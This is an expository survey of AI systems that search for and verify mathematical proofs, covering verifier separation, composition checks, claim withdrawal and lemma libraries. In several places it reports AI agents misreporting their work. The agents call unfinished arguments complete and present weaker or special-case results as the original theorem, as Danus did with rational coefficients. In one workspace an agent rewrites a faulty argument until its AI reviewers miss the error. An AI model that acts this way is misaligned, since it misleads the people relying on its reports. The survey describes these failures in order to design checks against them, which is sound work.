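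An and colleagues found that a model that writes a proof and checks it in the same session tends to accept its own errors, because the reasoning that produced them is still in its context. Liu and colleagues report that telling a model to check its own work reduces invented steps only slightly. Danus therefore gives the verifier the submission, the facts it cites and a checking procedure, but not the worker's reasoning. When EULER reruns a program or a Lean file, the checker receives the files and inputs, but not the original agent's judgment that the run succeeded.

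Planning agents create a different problem. Liu and colleagues observed that models summarize unfinished work too optimistically, for example by calling an argument "essentially complete" when it still depends on an unproved hypothesis. If the main agent could add facts, a summary like that could end up as a premise in another proof.

Agents may also prove the wrong statement. An and colleagues saw models change a quantifier, add an assumption or prove a special case, and present the result as the original theorem. Wolz (2026), in *Designing an Agentic Tool for AI-Assisted Mathematical Proofs*, proposes that the agent writing a proof should never also verify the statement. He draws on Terence Tao's warning that suspiciously short proofs often solve a misstated problem.

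Separating the roles does not make the judgments fully independent. Danus uses GPT-5.5 for both its workers and its verifier, and every reported Albilich run uses a single model for all the roles. In early versions of QED, separate calls to the same model still missed subtle flaws in that model's proofs, so An and colleagues added an option to combine several models. However, the runs that solved their five research projects each used only one. EULER mixes models from different companies. The later section on error rates discusses how much these choices reduce errors.

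### What acceptance rests on

For most prose proofs, acceptance means that one or more models read the argument and found no serious fault. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) describes one such system, Theoria, which breaks a solution into steps and has models judge each one. Theoria labels an answer "certified" if every step passes its rules, but the certificate doesn't carry a guarantee like that of Lean's kernel.

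Theoria can also repair a rejected step by adding a premise. The premise is supposed to be a standard convention in the field with a published source, but models decide whether the convention is appropriate and whether the source supports it. In L1, "n is an integer" would be a reasonable convention to add. The same procedure could also add a premise that removes the difficult case of a problem, so readers of a certified answer need to see which premises the system added.

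Acceptance also depends on how a system combines verdicts. In *Viva La Vida*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) traced every model call in a system that searched for a proof of an open problem about error-correcting codes. The system accepted an attempt only if three verifiers, based on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all approved it. Twelve attempts reached the verifiers, and none was accepted.

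In ten of the twelve cases, the Claude verifier returned an error or output the software could not read. The system stored these failures as refusals, so even a perfect proof would have failed. The people running it saw no warning, because the final result looked the same as a unanimous rejection on mathematical grounds.

Among the working verifiers, Gemini three times approved a claimed solution that GPT rejected. Nobody asked an expert to settle these disputes, and the problem remains open, but a system that relied on Gemini alone would have announced a solution each time. Twelve cases on one problem are too few to compare the models, but they show that a verification record should keep each verdict separately and distinguish a rejected proof from a check that never finished. EULER makes this distinction by giving software and mathematical failures different codes, so that it can repair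 the software and rerun the same candidate.

**Cited papers.** Research proofs depend on published theorems, and models often misquote them. An and colleagues found that, without a dedicated check, a high percentage of the citations in research-level proofs had some error, such as an invented theorem or a source that did not contain the stated result. QED's structural verifier now checks five things for each citation:

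- The link to the source works.
- The title and authors match.
- The statement appears at the place cited.
- The wording matches the source exactly.
- The proof satisfies all the conditions of the cited result.

*TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark for proofs in theoretical computer science, adapts QED's verification prompts and also compares cited statements with their original sources before scoring a proof. Albilich gives this work to its literature researcher, which records the exact theorem, its location and hypotheses, and its translation into the current problem's notation. The strict verifier then checks that record together with the step that uses the theorem. A result from the search engine counts as evidence only after this process.

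All of these checks test whether the proof uses the source correctly, not whether the source is right. Danus's verifier explicitly assumes that cited references are correct, and in one run this caused an error. Danus was working on a conjecture about singularities, which are points where a geometric object is not smooth. One of its sources gave a wrong definition of "nilpotent", a term that the literature uses inconsistently, and a step in the proof relied on that definition. The verifier accepted the step, and the mistake was found only when human experts read the finished manuscript. Danus then withdrew 23 facts, found a correct reference and rebuilt the proof.

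A correct source can cause trouble if an agent misreads it. In another run, Danus could not get a paper's source file, so it worked from the PDF and misread "dimension ≥ 3" as "dimension > 3". The theorem therefore seemed not to cover dimension three, and Danus reported that it could not finish that case. A human expert later found the mistake. The misreading made the theorem look weaker, so it delayed the proof without making it wrong. Reading > as ≥ would have been more dangerous, because Danus could have applied a theorem to a case it doesn't cover.

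**Computer algebra.** Albilich's researchers can run programs such as GAP, which performs calculations with groups. Each computation produces an artifact that records the mathematical question, the finite range of cases, the code, the output and the software version. The strict verifier reads the artifact and checks whether the output supports the claim, but it does not rerun the code. Gong and colleagues say such a claim is therefore only as trustworthy as the transcript of the computation.

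This affects some of Albilich's main results. Problem 20.2 in the Kourovka Notebook asks whether a certain kind of finite simple group can have a property called total 3-closure, which concerns the ways a group can permute objects. Albilich found a group that does. Its proof reduces the question to a finite set of configurations, uses GAP to check them, and then argues that they cover every case. The verifier can assess the reduction and the final argument by reading them, but it could accept wrong output if the code contained a bug that was hard to spot by reading. Human experts later verified the result.

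EULER reruns programs in an isolated environment, but Ren points out that running the same program twice shows only that the result is repeatable. In the search on the Zhao conjecture, rerunning the faulty first translation would have repeated its mistake. EULER eventually found a counterexample, a sequence of 12 elements with 4,095 nonempty subsequences. A second program checked these subsequences using separate code, so it could catch mistakes that a rerun would miss.

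EULER's accepted results rest on several kinds of evidence. In a test on 120 recent conjectures, EULER proved or refuted 13. Lean checked the critical steps of three, and an independent program or certificate check reproduced another three. For the remaining seven, acceptance depended on two mathematicians separately checking each argument.

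## Why can correct lemmas add up to a wrong theorem?

A proof can fail even when every lemma in it is true. For example, some prime number is even, and some prime number is greater than 2. A verifier should accept both statements, but a proof that combines them to get "an even prime greater than 2" is wrong, because they are true of different primes. Catching this kind of error requires a *composition check*, which tests whether separately accepted claims together prove the claim they are meant to support.

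### Six obligations

EULER checks six obligations before it lets lower claims support their parent, the claim above them. The table lists the obligations, which are Ren's, with a very small example of each.

| Obligation | What has to hold | How true claims can fail to combine |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter coverage | The lower claims cover every case of the parent | n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39, but n = 40 gives 1681 = 41². |
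| Interface compatibility | The output of each step meets the conditions of the next | Every nonconstant polynomial has a complex root, and a polynomial with a real root has a graph that meets the horizontal axis. The graph of x² + 1 never does, because its roots are not real. |
| Invariant compatibility | All steps use the same conventions | One lemma counts points, so a path through 4 points has length 4. Another counts steps, so a path of length 4 goes through 5 points. |
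| Well-founded descent | A chain of reductions comes to an end | A proof reduces case n to case n/2, rounded up. Starting from 7 it reaches 4, 2 and 1, and then 1 again forever. |
| Joint choice | One object has all the required properties at once | An even prime exists and a prime above 2 exists, but they are not the same prime. |
| Boundary coverage | The smallest and most extreme cases have their own proof | Dividing x² = x by x gives x = 1 and loses the solution x = 0. |

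In one of EULER's projects, incomplete parameter coverage left a conjecture unproved. The conjecture, AJT(5), states that for every invertible square matrix A over the integers modulo 5, some vector x with no zero entries gives a product Ax that also has no zero entries. EULER proved this for matrices of any size whose rows each have at most two nonzero entries. The proof uses a graph in which each variable is a point and each row with two nonzero entries is a line joining two points, and it removes the loose ends one at a time. A row with three nonzero entries cannot be drawn as a line between two points, so the method does not cover such rows. EULER recorded a theorem about sparse matrices and left the conjecture open.

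### A coverage table

EULER records the result of the composition check in a *coverage table*. Each row lists a region of the parent claim's cases, the lower claim meant to cover it, any difference in assumptions, the verification record and any connection still open. The check is complete only when every row is closed and overlapping rows use the same conventions.

One of EULER's candidate proofs shows that a lot can depend on how the rows fit together. It concerns groups made of rotations and an equal number of reflections. One such group has nine rotations, which are pairs of numbers modulo 3, and nine reflections. For this group, the candidate theorem implies that any list of 23 elements, with repeats allowed, contains 18 whose product in some order is the identity, and that 22 elements are not always enough. The second part is easy to check with a list of two copies of the rotation (1,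 0), two of (0, 1), one reflection and 17 copies of the identity. Any 18 of these include at least one of the first five, and no product of one or more of those five, in any order, is the identity.

The first part needs three cases, which depend on the number of reflections in the list:

| Reflections | Lower claim | What the join depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Some 18 rotations add up to zero | The list has at least 22 rotations, exactly as many as a published theorem requires |
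| 2 to 5 | Either 18 suitable elements exist, or many rotations lie in a smaller subgroup and the argument repeats there | Each repeat uses a strictly smaller subgroup, so the process ends |
| 6 or more | Nine pairs of elements, with suitable plus and minus signs, add up to zero | At least one of the nine pairs consists of reflections |

The division falls between 5 and 6 reflections because of the argument in the last row. Multiplying by a reflection reverses the sign of the rotations after it, so a selection can produce minus signs only if it contains reflections. With six reflections, the list has at most 17 rotations, which form at most eight pairs, so nine pairs must include some reflections. With five reflections, there are 18 rotations, and all nine pairs could be rotations. The argument would then fail, so this case needs the middle row.

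The ranges meet without a gap, but Ren still lists the result as a candidate. Independent reviewers have to read the proof line by line and confirm that it applies the published theorems correctly, and the Lean version lacks a proof of the remaining upper bound.

### From a computation back to the conjecture

How results are combined matters just as much when the lower result is a computation on a translated version of the problem. If a conjecture s implies a translated statement t, then disproving t disproves s, but proving t does not prove s. EULER therefore fixes in advance which results about t would settle s. In its main test, every wrong conclusion started from a valid result about the translated statement. Two covered more cases than the proof did, and one reversed the direction of the translation.

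The counterexample from earlier sections shows a return that worked. Zhao (2025), in *On zero-sum subsequences in a finite abelian group*, studies lists of elements, with repeats allowed, from finite groups in which the order of addition doesn't matter. Let D be the shortest length at which every list must contain a nonempty selection that adds up to zero. Let s(k) be the shortest length that forces such a selection with at most k elements. EULER tested the conjecture that s(D − 2) = D + 1 for every group that meets certain conditions.

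A program searching for a counterexample has to go through the selections from a list. EULER numbers the positions in the list and represents each selection by a *bit mask*, a string with a 1 for each position the selection includes and a 0 for each one it leaves out. For the list a, a, b, the mask 110 selects both copies of a, and 101 selects the first a and b.

EULER's first encoding kept only the values of the elements, so the two copies of a became one. This kind of error can produce a false counterexample. For example, if a list contains four copies of a that add up to zero, a program given only one copy will miss that selection and may report that the list has no short zero-sum selection. EULER caught the mistake by comparing the encoding with the original list, and the corrected encoding kept every position separate.

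The search then found a list of 12 elements in the group of quadruples (u, x, y, z), where u counts modulo 2 and the other entries count modulo 4:

- three copies of a = (0, 1, 0, 0)
- three copies of b = (0, 0, 1, 0)
- three copies of c = (0, 0, 0, 1)
- one copy each of p = (1, 2, 3, 3), q = (1, 3, 2, 3) and r = (1, 3, 3, 2)

Twelve positions give 2¹² − 1 = 4,095 nonempty selections. The program checked all of them and found nine that add up to zero, each with ten elements.

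A person can confirm this by hand. If a selection contains one or three of p, q and r, its sum has first entry 1, so it is not zero. A selection with none of them contains at most three copies each of a, b and c, which can't cancel modulo 4. That leaves selections with exactly two, such as p and q. Their sum is (0, 1, 1, 2), and cancelling it takes three copies of a, three of b and two of c, for a total of ten elements. The other two pairs work the same way. For each pair, there are three ways to choose the two copies of the element that is used only twice, which gives the nine selections.

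The last step is to return to the original statement. In this group D = 11, so the conjecture predicts s(9) = 12. The list has 12 elements and no zero-sum selection of nine or fewer, so s(9) is at least 13. A reviewer also had to confirm that the group meets the conjecture's conditions:

- It has rank 4, and the conjecture requires at least 2.
- D agrees with the standard formula, which gives 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 11.
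- Its exponent, the number of times one must add any element to itself to be sure of reaching zero, is 4. The conjecture requires it to be at most D − 2 = 9 and less than (D − 1)/2 = 5.
- It is not the one group that the conjecture excludes by name.

If any condition had failed, the program's output would still have been correct, but it would not have refuted the conjecture. Zhao proves that s(D − 2) is at most D + 2 for groups of this kind, so the value here is exactly 13. The list does not refute the same paper's broader conjecture, about how far upper bounds of this form extend, because that conjecture allows 13.

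### Reaching the root statement

Albilich makes the final composition check a separate job. As Gong and colleagues describe it, the integration verifier can accept a route to the root statement only under these conditions:

- The strict verifier has accepted the last inference in the route.
- It has also accepted every premise in the route's dependency closure.
- No blocking debt remains anywhere in that closure.
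- The route's conclusion is the root statement itself, an equivalent statement or a stronger one. If it is stronger, the integration verifier must check explicitly that it implies the root.

The last condition addresses a mistake that Danus made in its largest run. The problem asked for an algebraic object called a tangent class with integer coefficients. Danus declared the task finished after constructing one with rational coefficients, which is a weaker result, much as solving an equation in fractions is weaker than solving it in whole numbers. Liu and colleagues report that human experts noticed the difference, after which Danus produced the integer version. The facts accepted before the correction were all correct as stated.

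Accumulating accepted claims also doesn't guarantee progress toward the root. Gong and colleagues ran Albilich on Problem 21.142 with and without the PhD advisor, the agent that redirects the search. Without the advisor, the run verified 18 claims and integrated 16 routes, all of which established intermediate results rather than the root. With the advisor, the run verified only ten claims but solved the problem. The comparison covers one problem with one run per setup, and the developers stopped the unsuccessful run before it had used its full allowance, so it might have succeeded later. Still, a progress report based on the number of verified claims would have ranked the unsuccessful run above the successful one.

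### New errors in the finished paper

Once the root statement is in the graph, someone has to turn the graph into a paper. Liu and colleagues found that this step creates mathematics that no verifier has checked. A readable paper merges several facts into one sentence, reorders them, and adds reductions such as "it suffices to show", and each of these changes can introduce an error. Copying out every fact in order would avoid the problem, but their theorem on matroids (structures that generalize linear independence) rests on 664 facts, so the result would be unreadable.

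Suppose a fact states that a function f is bounded on every closed interval, and the paper shortens this to "f is bounded". The function f(x) = x satisfies the first statement but not the second. If the next paragraph relies on the shortened version, the paper has a false step even though the graph is sound. Liu and colleagues repeatedly saw this pattern, in which the results and overall route were correct but the written reasoning failed where several facts had been merged into one.

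Danus therefore sends the complete manuscript back to the verifier, even though the verifier has already accepted every fact it is based on. If the manuscript is too long for one pass, the main agent divides it into self-contained parts. Each part ends in a main result and states the earlier results it relies on. When the verifier finds a gap, the main agent retrieves the original facts and writes them out more fully, without adding new ones.

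In a paper on singularities, the first draft misstated a key lemma although the facts behind it were correct. The verifier rejected the draft, and Danus repaired it without human help. *Tangent classes of matroids and wonderful compactifications* (Cheng and Liu, 2026) reproduces what Danus wrote and adds only editorial comments. The verifier checked that text and Danus corrected it section by section, but Lemma 8.7 still lacked a valid justification when the human authors read the result. The lemma is true, and a short proof fills the gap.

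### Withdrawing a claim

Verifiers sometimes accept false claims, so a system also needs a way to undo acceptance. *Withdrawal* removes the accepted status of a claim and of every claim that depends on it. Jiang and colleagues state the rule for Ansatz as a formula. If F is the set of accepted facts and u is the faulty one, then:

R(u) = {u} ∪ Desc(u)

F′ = F \ R(u)

Here Desc(u) is the set of facts that depend on u, directly or through other facts, and F′ is what remains after Ansatz removes them all. Danus uses the same rule. The other two systems attach withdrawal to different objects:

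| System | What causes a withdrawal | What loses its status | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danus | An error in a fact or in a source it cites | The fact and all facts that depend on it | All other facts |
| Ansatz | The main agent revokes a fact | The fact and its declared descendants | Other facts, earlier verdicts and shared notes |
| Albilich | A change in the dependencies of an integrated route | The route's integration | Unaffected claims and the full history |
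| EULER | A faulty translation or a changed claim | Conclusions that use the affected version | Results on the translated side, unrelated routes and old records |

In Ansatz, the main agent might also revoke u while the verifier is still checking a worker's proof that cites it. Ansatz checks for revoked premises before the verifier starts and again before storing the new fact. The second check keeps a proof out of the graph if one of its premises was revoked during the review.

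Albilich rechecks an integrated route whenever one of its dependencies changes. It withdraws the integration and sends the route back for repair in four cases: a required claim loses its verified status, an agent replaces an accepted inference, a new blocking debt appears, or the route no longer has the recorded relation to the root. In a comparison, Gong and colleagues credit Albilich with this kind of invalidation and mark it as absent from Danus. That seems too harsh, since Danus has a rule for removing dependent facts.

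When a claim fails, EULER tries to withdraw only what depends on it. If a translation fails for some objects, EULER withdraws the conclusions about the original problem that relied on it, but keeps any theorem about the translated objects whose proof never used the translation. In the dihedral project, an intermediate inequality failed when EULER tested it on finite examples. EULER withdrew the inequality, and the main argument survived because it didn't depend on it. If a withdrawn claim was part of a larger claim's proof, the coverage table shows which parent claim has lost a case.

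When each citation names a version of a claim, withdrawing a faulty version affects only the claims that cite that version. Suppose reviewers approve "every whole number above 1 has a prime factor" as version 1, and an agent later changes "above 1" to "from 1 upward". Version 2 is false, because 1 has no prime factor. If citations gave only the claim's name, the system would withdraw every theorem that used the claim, including those that needed only the correct version. In EULER, a repaired claim gets new verification records, and the old ones remain as evidence of what reviewers checked and why the system withdrew the claim.

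### Premises that nobody declared

Withdrawal can follow only the dependencies in the record. To see what happens when one is missing, suppose a verifier wrongly accepts the general form of the prime formula from the first table, and workers build on it:

- F1: n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n.
- F2: 1681 is prime.
- F3: 1681 has exactly two divisors.

The proof of F2 puts n = 40 into F1, and the proof of F3 uses F2. If the workers declare both links, then R(F1) = {F1, F2, F3}, and withdrawing F1 removes all three. But the worker who proved F2 might treat the formula as well known and declare no premises. Then R(F1) = {F1}, and F2 and F3 remain accepted even though 1681 = 41 × 41. Version numbers don't help, because F2 doesn't cite any version of F1. A structural check also passes, because every edge points to a stored claim and the graph has no cycle.

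Ren writes that dependency graphs confine a later correction to the conclusions that rely on the faulty step, but this is true only if the graph records that reliance. The restart experiment described earlier tested only whether EULER follows known links, because Ren compared EULER's withdrawals with a list of dependencies fixed in advance. A premise missing from both the graph and the list would have gone unnoticed.

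An undeclared premise is most likely to be caught before the proof is accepted. Danus and Ansatz give the verifier the proof and the facts it cites, so a step that uses anything else should look unjustified. However, a verifier that already treats the premise as true may fill it in without flagging it, as expert readers often do. This is harmless if the premise is true, so the risk is greatest for a false statement that sounds standard.

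Published sources are another weak point. Danus's edges connect facts to other facts, so a paper cited in a proof is not a node in the graph. When experts found the faulty definition of "nilpotent" described earlier, the edges could not show which facts had used it directly. Someone had to identify those facts before the edges could be used to find and withdraw the facts that depended on them.

When Ansätze analyzes an existing manuscript, it has to find the dependencies itself. It separates links that come from the manuscript's own references from links that a model has inferred, and it passes errors along only the first group, so a wrongly inferred link can't make a sound theorem look doubtful. But if an author uses a lemma without citing it, Ansätze won't pass an error in the lemma on to the theorem, even when the model has inferred the link.

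A dependency can also disappear when a system copies a claim. In the proof search that Xu and colleagues traced, a program collected 93 lemmas for later use. It took 24 of them from arguments that had failed review, and it left out the context that showed this. Some of those 24 may be true, but an agent that later retrieves one cannot tell from the stored text that it came from a rejected argument.

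## How are lemmas and failed attempts kept for reuse?

Besides accepted claims, a long proof search produces plans, tested examples, obstacles and abandoned approaches. An agent that can't see this history may repeat earlier work. Danus therefore has a memory outside its fact graph. Each worker keeps a private log, and all the workers share a record of plans, promising directions, dead ends, examples and counterexamples. Agents can consult this memory but can't cite it as a premise.

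A record of a failed proof attempt should distinguish a failed method from a false statement. Take Lagrange's theorem that every positive whole number is the sum of four squares, where 0 counts as a square. One approach is to keep subtracting the largest square that fits. For 23 this gives 16 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 1, which is five squares, so the method fails. But 23 is not a counterexample to the theorem, because 23 = 9 + 9 + 4 + 1. An attempt to prove that three squares are always enough fails because the statement is false, since 7 needs four. If the memory recorded only that both attempts failed, a later agent might give up on the true theorem or keep trying to prove the false statement. When Danus's main agent asks GPT-5.5-pro for advice, Liu and colleagues therefore require it to classify each stalled approach as a failure of the method or as evidence against the statement.

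### The exploration graph in Ansatz

Ansatz connects material of this kind in an *exploration graph*, which it keeps alongside its fact graph. A node can be an accepted fact, a named goal or one of twelve types of record, such as a plan, a proof attempt, an obstacle, a counterexample or a dead end. Jiang and colleagues define fourteen relations between nodes:

| Purpose | Relations |
|---|---|
| Organize goals and approaches | addresses, decomposes-into, alternative-of, depends-on |
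| Attach evidence and obstacles | supports, refutes, blocks |
| Connect stages of the research | refines, promoted-to |
| Record changes in guidance | supersedes, prioritizes |
| Transform a goal | reduces-to, equivalent-to, generalizes |

Each link also records who made it, when and why.

Suppose a worker plans to prove Lagrange's theorem for primes and then extend it to all other numbers by multiplication. The two subgoals are to prove that every prime is a sum of four squares and that the product of two sums of four squares is also a sum of four squares. The worker puts both in one *AND group* because the plan needs both, just as a proof needs all of its joint premises. A plan based on the harder three-square theorem would be an alternative with its own subgoals. The attempt that failed at 23 also stays in the graph, linked to that counterexample.

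AND groups help with the composition errors described in the previous section. If a plan splits a problem into local pieces, its group must include a step that puts the pieces back together. In this example, that step is the product rule.

While the workers continue, a separate agent, the *curator*, assesses each node and marks it as open, active, blocked, dead or closed. A plan is complete only when every subgoal in its AND group is complete, and one failed subgoal ends that plan but not its alternatives. If a worker has reduced P to Q, the curator needs both a proof of Q and an accepted proof that Q implies P. Here P is Lagrange's theorem and Q is the case of primes, so the proof that Q implies P uses the product rule.

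The curator can also score a node from 0 to 1 for how promising it is. It weighs the likely progress toward the target, favours directions that workers have explored less, and considers how many accepted facts depend on a result. The curator follows no fixed formula, but must explain each score and cite its evidence. Workers then see a ranked list of open plans and goals. If someone adds a link to a node after its last assessment, Ansatz marks the assessment as out of date. It doesn't do this when the text of the cited evidence changes, so some scores can become out of date unnoticed.

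The curator is a language model and can apply the rules wrongly. The software checks only that the curator's statuses and scores are valid. But the curator can't submit or revoke facts, and closing a goal doesn't make it an accepted claim. A bad assessment can therefore waste a lot of effort without putting a false claim into the fact graph.

### Search over claims in pAI/MSc

pAI/MSc makes the same kind of choice with a fixed formula. Its optional *best-first search*, which always pursues the highest-scoring options, works in four steps:

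1. A controller selects open claims from the claim graph and generates several proof strategies for each.
2. It scores every strategy.
3. It runs the best ones in parallel, each in its own copy of the workspace.
4. It drops low-scoring branches. A failed branch can start a new branch to debug it, up to a set depth.

Abdelmoneum and colleagues give the parts of the score these weights:

score = 0.40 × promise + 0.25 × impact + 0.15 × cost efficiency + 0.10 × shallowness + 0.10 × diversity

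A language model estimates how promising a strategy is. Impact measures how many later claims a success would unblock. The last two terms favour shorter chains of reasoning and strategies unlike those already under way.

Suppose each part of the score runs from 0 to 1 and two strategies differ only in promise and impact. Strategy A has promise 0.9 and impact 0.2, which contribute 0.36 + 0.05 = 0.41. Strategy B has promise 0.6 and impact 1, which contribute 0.24 + 0.25 = 0.49. The controller ranks B higher, although A looks more likely to work, because many other claims depend on B's result.

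The search saves its state and branches as files, so a person can later see which strategies it tried. A typical run with the mathematical agents costs $20 to $60, or $60 to $180 with the search. Abdelmoneum and colleagues have not tested whether the search finds better proofs, and leave this to future work.

### Finding a fact again

Once a fact graph has thousands of entries, an agent needs a way to find the few that matter. Ansatz starts with a keyword search using BM25, a standard ranking formula that gives more weight to rare words. If a store has N documents and a word appears in d of them, the word's weight is

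log(1 + (N − d + ½) / (d + ½))

In a store of 1,000 facts, a word that appears in 500 has a weight of about 0.7, while a word that appears in 5 has a weight of about 5.2. The rest of the formula limits the effect of repeated words and long documents.

Keyword search misses relevant facts that use different words. After an agent picks a fact from the results, Ansatz therefore follows the links around it:

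1. It returns the fact's declared predecessors, the premises of its proof.
2. It reports how many facts directly depend on it and lists them if the agent asks.
3. It adds nearby facts from the exploration graph. These are linked to the chosen fact directly or through one other node, such as a shared goal.

For example, a search for "prime" would find the prime case of Lagrange's theorem but might miss the product rule, which doesn't mention primes. If both facts are linked to the same goal, the last step finds the product rule. The agent receives the statements and the paths between them, and opens the full proofs separately. A worker who uses one of these facts in a proof still has to declare it as a premise, because being nearby in the exploration graph doesn't make it one.

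Ansatz's agents looked up neighbouring facts 834 times on the ten problems of First Proof's second batch, with 343 of those lookups on a single problem. The agents therefore do consult the memory, but Jiang and colleagues point out that showing the retrieved facts were useful would require tracing them into later proofs.

**Results from other projects.** Ansatz can also let agents search earlier projects, although this is off by default. They can retrieve the statements of accepted facts, negative findings such as dead ends and counterexamples, and lessons that curators wrote about their own scoring mistakes. For example, a curator might learn not to give a high score to a plan that splits a problem into pieces until someone has proved the step that joins them. A new curator starts with the 20 most recent lessons.

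A worker who finds a useful statement this way must prove it again and get it past the verifier before using it as a premise. The original verifier may have been wrong, and if the old project later withdrew the claim, the withdrawal would spread only through that project's graph. The two projects may also define terms differently. For example, Lagrange's theorem is false in a project where "square" means the square of a positive whole number, since 5 is then not a sum of four squares. Proving the statement again takes time, but the worker at least knows what to aim for. Negative findings need no new proof because agents use them only as guidance, though a mistaken one could steer agents away from a good approach.

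### A workspace for mathematicians

Ansatz and pAI/MSc keep these records mainly for their agents. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind workspace that shows such records to a mathematician during the work. The user first agrees on a question and a set of goals with a coordinating agent. That agent then starts parallel *workstreams*, which share files and each produce a report. A workstream counts as complete only when every AI reviewer has approved its report. If a workstream can't get approval, its report stays in the workspace with a warning, and the user can open it or suggest another approach.

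The workspace records uncertainty. Version histories show how claims changed and where reviewers questioned them, margin notes give the source of a claim, and highlighting marks passages where the review stalled. Zheng and colleagues observed that mathematicians tend to take neat typesetting as a sign of rigor, and these features are partly meant to counter this tendency.

Marc Lackenby's work on Problem 21.10 from the Kourovka Notebook shows how a rejected proof can be useful. A presentation describes a group by generators and relations between them. The problem is whether every finite group has a presentation that would define an infinite group if any one relation were removed. The group with two elements has such a presentation, with one generator a and the relation a² = 1, because without that relation the powers of a never repeat. Adding the redundant relation a⁴ = 1 breaks the property,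 because the group stays finite when that relation is removed.

The system started one workstream to prove the statement and another to disprove it. An agent found presentations without the property, but noted that this didn't settle the question because the same groups might have other presentations. A reviewer then noticed a method that could prove the statement. The system marked the resulting proof as incorrect because it had a gap. Lackenby read the proof and the objection and realized he knew how to fill the gap, and the system then wrote a complete proof. Keeping the full proof with the objection, rather than only a note that the attempt had failed, preserved the strategy and showed where the gap was.

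The marks of uncertainty aren't fully reliable. Zheng and colleagues found that an agent that can't repair an argument sometimes rewrites it until the reviewers no longer notice the error, so the workspace shows an approved report with no warning. They say this is relatively rare. In other cases, the agents and reviewers never agree, and the reasoning gets worse with each revision. Only a small number of mathematicians had access, and some found the system less useful than Lackenby did.

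Zheng and colleagues also report that the system solved 23 of 48 problems (48%) on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level questions. The underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 19%. But the system probably used more computation than earlier entrants and had literature search and reviewers, so the result doesn't show how much its memory of failed attempts contributed.

### Three kinds of lemma library

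The simplest lemma library is a file of informal notes, such as `lemma_library.md` in pAI/MSc. Rethlas keeps its definitions, lemmas and final theorem in a single document, which a worker repeatedly edits. Liu and colleagues replaced this document with a graph in Danus because several workers can't easily edit one file at once, and each would have to read the whole proof to work on a small part of it. With a graph, a worker can retrieve just the facts needed for the current claim.

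A fact graph also keeps accepted results that the final proof doesn't need. In the matroid project, Danus accepted 3,157 facts, and the final theorem depends on only 664 of them. The others include a second derivation of one bound and a group of conditional results. They could be useful in later work, but they still rest on a model's judgment.

Formal libraries store proofs that the kernel has checked, but they differ in who checks the definitions. Human experts review Mathlib, including its definitions and how well new material fits with the rest. *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, by thequantummilkman, describes the pressure that AI-generated contributions put on these reviewers' limited time. The post discusses a proposal from Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin, called "merely true", for a separate library that would accept anything proved, regardless of duplication, generality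 or documentation.

Tau Ceti is a separate library for AI-generated Lean code, and contributions need more than a valid proof to be accepted. Mathematicians write and review its *roadmaps*, which set out the mathematics to formalize. AI agents write the code, and other AI agents review each proposed change. People write the review rules, which cover criteria such as correctness, generality, documentation and ease of reuse. Under these rules, reviewers look for wrong formalizations and for *vacuous* statements, which are true only because nothing satisfies their assumptions, such as "Every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square." Automated builds and checks for unapproved axioms must also pass. The TauCetiProject page on GitHub lists a public archive of the AI reviews.

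Tau Ceti builds on Mathlib and follows its design decisions. Its maintainers don't submit material to Mathlib, but Mathlib's contributors may take material from Tau Ceti and rework it.

| Library | What a later proof inherits | What still needs checking |
|---|---|---|
| Informal notes | A statement and whatever its author wrote about it | The proof and all its assumptions |
| Graph of model-accepted facts | A statement, a proof and declared premises | The verifier's judgment and any undeclared premises |
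| Tau Ceti | A kernel-checked proof with AI-written definitions | Whether the definitions mean what they should |
| Mathlib | A kernel-checked proof with human-reviewed definitions | Whether the theorem is the one the new proof needs |

Tau Ceti's documentation calls AI-written definitions "a priori, untrustworthy". Its maintainers hope to establish trust partly by using the definitions to prove many further theorems. If a library's definition of a prime mistakenly included 1, for example, nobody could prove that every number factors into primes in exactly one way, because 6 would equal both 2 × 3 and 1 × 2 × 3. The failed proof would expose the mistake. Buzzard makes a similar point on Xena about Tau Ceti's statement of the classification of finite simple groups. He says the strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that an AI system managed to prove it. Such evidence is weaker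 for a definition that few theorems use.

Reservoir is an index of Lean packages, and its *TauCeti* page lists nine packages that depend on the library, including one for verified computer algebra. An error in a Tau Ceti definition can pass into those packages without causing any proof to fail.

### Searching the published literature

Most mathematics is in neither kind of formal library, so agents also need to search papers and books. Ordinary search engines return whole papers, but a proof usually needs one particular theorem. AI systems that miss an existing theorem may waste effort or overstate their results. Alexander, Leonen and colleagues (2026) note in *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems* that some systems have "solved" Erdős problems that mathematicians had settled decades earlier.

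The search service TheoremSearch covers 9.2 million statements, nearly all from preprints. A language model first writes a short description of each theorem in plain English, called a slogan. Another model turns the slogans and the user's query into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The service returns the theorems whose slogans are closest to the query. AI agents can use it directly while working on a proof.

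To test TheoremSearch, three mathematicians wrote 111 descriptions of theorems they knew. It returned the right theorem among the first 20 results for 45% of the queries, compared with 27% for Gemini 3 Pro and 19.8% for ChatGPT 5.2 with web search. Because TheoremSearch missed more than half of the theorems, failing to find a result with it is poor evidence that the result is new.

Slogans make theorems easier to find, but they can leave out conditions. For example, a prime is a sum of two squares if it leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. The slogan "certain primes are sums of two squares" would help an agent find this theorem, but an agent that relied on it might apply the theorem to 7, which is not a sum of two squares.

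*Matlas* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is meant to make the conditions on each statement visible. Its 8.07 million statements were extracted from 435,000 journal papers and 1,900 textbooks. Many make little sense alone because they use phrases like "let G be as in Definition 2.1". Matlas builds a dependency graph for each document and expands the statements in order, starting with those that depend on nothing else. When it reaches a theorem, it can add the definitions the theorem uses, which it has already expanded. Danus's workers, main agent and verifier all search the literature through Matlas.

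Matlas uses text recognition to extract text from PDFs, so it can misread symbols. A statement like "dimension ≥ 3", which Danus once misread in a PDF, still needs checking against the original. Ju and colleagues give no figures for how often Matlas finds the right theorem.

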